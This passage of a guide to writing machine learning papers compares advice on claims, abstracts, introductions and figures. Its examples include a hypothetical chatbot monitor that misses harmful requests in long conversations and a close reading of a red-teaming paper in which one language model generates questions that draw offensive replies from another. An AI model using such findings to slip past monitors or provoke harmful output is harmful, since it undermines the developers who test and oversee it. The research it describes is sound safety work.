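All these data predate the models of late 2026, which can write short, active sentences when given a style file like max-andr's. Plain prose may soon be as poor a sign of research quality as complex prose is, though it will still save readers time. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would hurt unknown first authors most. Their best response is to make each claim easy to check by reporting exactly what they compared and how many trials they ran, and by releasing the code.

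## What do other guides add on claims, abstracts, introductions and figures?

The other guides help with decisions that come before wording and that the rules credited to Perez don't cover: what the paper claims, how early readers learn of it, and what they can learn from the figures alone. The guides mostly agree that a paper needs one main idea, a specific result in the abstract, and figures that make sense without the text. They disagree about how soon to state the result and how much a caption should explain.

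### Choosing a problem and planning the paper

In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning systems, recommends testing a project by imagining that every experiment has worked and writing the conclusion. This takes an hour and needs no experiments. If his conclusion can only repeat the results, he drops the project. He works first on the part most likely to fail, and he starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. He judges a contribution by how many months later someone else would have made it, so he looks for problems that suit his own mix of skills.

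A student with one project and a fixed deadline can't abandon four papers out of five. The test is still useful, because a student who has nothing to write in the imagined conclusion can ask a supervisor for a better question while there is time to switch.

Michael Black, who directs a computer vision department, gives his students a longer list of questions in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper*. They have to complete the sentence "My hypothesis is…", explain the paper in three sentences, and identify its "nugget", the insight that makes an unsolved problem solvable, as distinct from the method built on it. Black's example is his early work on estimating motion in video. Other researchers had concentrated on cases that broke only one of their two main assumptions. Black saw that one statistical treatment could handle cases that broke either.

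Several guides recommend writing before the results are final. Black suggests preparing a talk first, because a speaker has to explain things in an order that listeners can follow. Foerster's *How to ML Paper* recommends writing the abstract early, since changing a sentence is easier than discovering late that the experiments don't support the story. Authors who write early may grow attached to their story and ignore results that contradict it. They can reduce this risk by noting, next to each planned claim, what result would make them drop it.

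### Claims

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda asks for one to three specific new claims within a single theme, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Carlini allows one idea, and Black asks for one story. The difference is small, since several claims can support one idea. A paper on the chatbot monitor from the previous section could claim that the monitor misses more harmful requests in longer conversations, that training on short conversations causes the misses, and that training on longer ones prevents them.

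Nanda distinguishes five kinds of claim, which need different evidence. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the authors need |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | The monitor missed at least one harmful request in a long conversation. | One trustworthy case |
| Systematic | Monitors generally miss more harmful requests in longer conversations. | Tests of several monitors on varied conversations |
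| Hedged | Our results suggest that short training conversations cause these misses. | Evidence that favours this cause without ruling out others |
| Narrow | Our monitor misses the fewest requests in English conversations of more than 50 turns. | A fair comparison with the best alternatives in that setting |
| Guarantee | The monitor never misses a harmful request. | A proof, which Nanda has never found convincing in deep learning |

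Precise terms make any of these claims easier to check. *ML Paper Writing Philosophy & Best Practices* credits Steinhardt with replacing "performance" with the quantity measured, such as accuracy or latency. Zachary Lipton goes further in Approximately Correct's *Heuristics for Scientific Writing (a Machine Learning Perspective)* (2018), where he wants no qualified reader to be able to dispute any sentence, even out of context. He would therefore change "outperforms Y on most datasets" to "outperforms Y on many datasets", because a reviewer could always find a collection of datasets in which "most" is false. "On 9 of the 12 datasets we tested" is just as hard to dispute as "many" and more informative.

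The companion document gives bad advice when it tells authors to always replace "combine" and "extend" with "develop" or "propose" so that their work sounds less incremental. An author who combined two existing methods should say so. Foerster warns against blurring the line between earlier work and one's own, and Nanda wants the introduction to be extremely clear about what is new.

Nanda also wants authors to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, then ask whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For example, the monitor might miss more requests in long conversations only because those requests were subtler. The authors could check this by putting the same requests into short and long conversations.

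Authors tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline, the existing method it has to beat. Beating a poorly tuned baseline shows that the new method works, but not that anyone should use it. Black suggests building the simplest alternative first, because it is often hard to beat. If the new method has several parts, both guides advise changing one at a time (an ablation study), so that readers can tell which part helped.

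Nanda also distrusts results that are barely statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and many fields accept anything below 0.05. Nanda cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, which succeeded for 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less but only 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. For exploratory work he wants p-values below 0.001, because researchers could have tested so many hypotheses. The psychology figures may not carry over to machine learning, where authors can often resolve a borderline result by running more trials.

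### The abstract

Farquhar recommends five sentences:

1. What the authors achieved.
2. Why it is hard and important.
3. How they did it, with keywords that specialists would look for.
4. The evidence that it works.
5. More evidence, with the most remarkable number in one of these last two sentences.

Nanda begins an abstract with an uncontroversial fact that shows which part of the field the paper belongs to. The second sentence gives the problem, the third states the main contribution, and a fourth can clarify that contribution. The next few sentences each give one piece of evidence or one further claim, and the last one or two explain why the work matters and how strong the evidence is.

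Farquhar puts the result first and Nanda puts it third. In his own papers, Carlini usually starts with the topic, but he starts with the result when the topic is already widely known or the paper is for a very specific audience. That seems a good way to choose. Almost everyone agrees that an abstract should include a number. The abstracts of Carlini's favourite papers each have at least one, and Lipton sees no reason to make readers hunt for a good result.

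Perez names one of his own papers in particular as an example of the checklist's style. It is about red teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. The abstract of Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, has eight sentences and about 200 words, and fits Nanda's order well:

| Sentence | Content | Step in Nanda's order |
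|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpredictable harms often prevent the release of language models | Context and problem |
| 2 | Earlier researchers relied on people to write test cases | Problem |
| 3 | Human work is expensive, so the tests are few and similar | Problem |
| 4 | The authors use one language model to generate tests for another | Main contribution |
| 5 | A classifier finds tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot | Evidence, with a number |
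| 6 | The authors explore several ways of generating tests | Further detail |
| 7 | Different prompts reveal four other kinds of harm | Further evidence |
| 8 | The approach is one promising tool among many that developers need | Importance and strength of the claim |

The fourth sentence is the best. It describes the method in ordinary words and puts "red teaming" in brackets afterwards, so readers who don't know the term can still follow it. The last sentence is suitably modest. The abstract also follows most of the sentence rules credited to Perez. For example, "we" is the subject of four sentences, and "this" never appears without a noun after it.

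The numbers could be more informative. "Tens of thousands" is hard to judge without the total number of questions. In the paper, the simplest method produced 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier judged offensive. The sixth sentence mentions several methods but leaves out a striking result. Reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model for questions that draw offensive replies, raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", so they were much less varied. The seventh sentence packs four findings into about 60 words, although Nanda advises giving each idea its own sentence.

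A version in Farquhar's order could have about 80 words:

> We use one language model to find questions that make another reply offensively. Developers need to find such failures before release, but handwritten test cases are expensive and cover too little. We generate questions by prompting and reinforcement learning, and use a classifier to detect offensive replies. Of 500,000 questions from the simplest method, 3.7% drew offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but most of those questions contained the same word.

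This version gives specialists the result sooner and lets them judge it better. But it leaves out the other harms, so someone who studies leaks of private data might not realise the paper is relevant. The original is also easier for readers who have never wondered how developers test chatbots. The original's fourth and fifth sentences, with the new numbers added, would probably serve most readers best.

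Writers who open with context can easily write an empty first sentence. Lipton would delete a first sentence that could begin any machine learning paper. The first sentence by Perez and colleagues passes this test because it is about harm to users. Nanda's example opening, "Thinking models have recently become state-of-the-art across many reasoning tasks", barely passes.

Black offers a fill-in-the-blanks abstract for authors who are stuck. It alternates between problems and solutions, with "Unfortunately" before the first problem and "In contrast" before the first solution. The companion document, under Perez's name, lists "Unfortunately" among the fillers to delete. Perez's own abstract uses "However" where Black's template has "Unfortunately".

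### The introduction

The introduction repeats the abstract at greater length, with room for definitions and earlier work. Maddison adapted Foerster's plan, in which each question gets about one sentence in the abstract and one paragraph in the introduction.

| Part | Nanda | Farquhar | Maddison, after Foerster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The topic, the question and why it matters | The result and why it is hard and important | The aim and why it is relevant |
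| Middle | Background, then the main claim and its evidence | The approach and how it differs from earlier work, then the evidence | Why the problem is hard, the solution, then the evidence |
| End | Implications, then a list of claims | Two to four contributions | A list of contributions |
| Length | No fixed limit | About one page, or 1.5 at most | About one paragraph per question |

Farquhar puts the result first partly because, when he reads papers, he skips opening paragraphs about the field's importance, though he knows he may miss something. Nanda spends two paragraphs on context because authors who have worked on a project for months forget how little their readers know about it. Farquhar's plan is better for problems that readers already know, and Nanda's is better for unfamiliar ones.

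Maddison advises junior researchers to follow the standard format closely, since reviewers expect it and readers who skim know where to look. He compares it to an API, the fixed set of requests through which one program gets information from another. Authors can bend the rules once they understand them.

Carlini had a good reason to break his own two-page limit for introductions. In 2020 he submitted a paper on stealing a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to a cryptography conference that rarely accepted machine learning papers. He spent three pages persuading cryptographers that the attack was a form of code-breaking. At a machine learning conference, an introduction that long would take up at least a third of the paper, and most reviewers wouldn't need it.

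The list of contributions should contain results, not activities. A reader can check the claim "We show that a monitor misses 20% of harmful requests in conversations of more than 50 turns", while "We study monitoring in long conversations" only describes what the researchers worked on. Farquhar allows each item one line in a single-column paper and two lines in a double-column one. Black recommends putting the contributions in one place so that reviewers, who are asked on review forms for a short summary of the key ideas, can find them easily.

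### Figure 1 and the other figures

Figure 1 should convey the most important thing in the paper. Farquhar places it at the top right of the first page in a two-column paper, and at the top of the second page in a one-column paper. It can show the main result, the problem with existing methods, or a simple diagram of the new method. Black considers a diagram of the whole system the least useful of these on a first page, unless it is simple enough to understand quickly.

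The guides disagree most about captions. *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, an online list about machine learning papers, restricts captions to describing the data and leaves interpretation to the main text. Carlini wants a caption to give the figure's message in one sentence, and considers a figure without such a message too complicated. Nanda would add context and key technical details, while Lipton limits captions to three lines.

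Carlini and Nanda have the better case, because a reader who skips the text, as Perez often does, will never find an interpretation placed there. Lipton's limit is still a useful check on length. A caption for the monitor paper could be:

> The monitor missed 20% of harmful requests in conversations of more than 50 turns, but 5% in conversations of fewer than 10. Bars show the share missed out of 200 requests (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals.

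Its first sentence gives the message, and the second explains how to read the chart. By comparison, Perez and colleagues' caption for Figure 1 describes the three steps of their method in one clear sentence but gives no result.

Each figure should have a single message, so *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* recommends splitting a figure that has several. Nanda likes to combine several key graphs into Figure 1, which fits this rule if they all support the same claim. For example, two graphs showing that the monitor and a rival both get worse in long conversations belong together, but a graph of their running costs should go in a separate figure.

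The practical rules are easier to apply:

- **Labels:** Give every axis a title and, where there is one, a unit. State whether higher or lower is better if it isn't obvious.
- **Font size:** Make the text in figures about as large as the paper's body text, so that nobody has to zoom in. Check this after shrinking the figure to fit its column.
- **Colour:** Colour only the one or two lines that matter and leave the rest grey. Keep the same colour for the same method throughout the paper. Avoid contrasting red with green, which about 4% of people have trouble telling apart, and check that the figure works in black and white.
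- **Colour scales:** On a heatmap, which shows numbers as colours, make zero white. If the values run from negative to positive, use a different colour on each side of zero.
- **File format:** Save graphs as vector files such as PDFs, which stay sharp at any size. Use a high-resolution image only when a graph has so many points that the vector file becomes very large.

Perez also recommends logarithmic axes for many quantities in language model research, such as a model's size or the amount of computation. This advice comes from *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, not the checklist. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law, *y* = *ax*<sup>*b*</sup>, appears as a straight line with slope *b*, because log *y* = log *a* + *b* log *x*. In his work on jailbreaking,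 Perez and his co-authors found a power law only after they had also transformed the success rate. A caption should mention any such transformation, because few readers will guess it.

Authors also need to compare the finished figures with the text. Farquhar often reviews papers that describe their own graphs incorrectly. He recommends telling readers which line or point supports each claim, which also makes the author check the graph again. Black starts much earlier, sketching the figures on a whiteboard and putting photographs of the sketches in the draft. The sketches show which experiments the paper needs while there is still time to run them.

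### Which guide helps at which stage

The long guides have more than 5,000 words, and the medium ones roughly 1,000 to 2,500.

| Guide | Length | Main concern | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Long | Important problems and a single idea | Before the project starts |
| Black | Long | Insight, story and presentation | While planning experiments |
| Nanda | Long | Specific claims and sound evidence | When the main results are in |
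| Foerster, adapted by Maddison | Medium | Standard structure | While outlining |
| Farquhar | Medium | The contents of each section | While writing the first draft |
| Lipton | Medium | Statements that reviewers can't dispute | While revising |
| *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* | Short | Clear figures | While finishing the figures |
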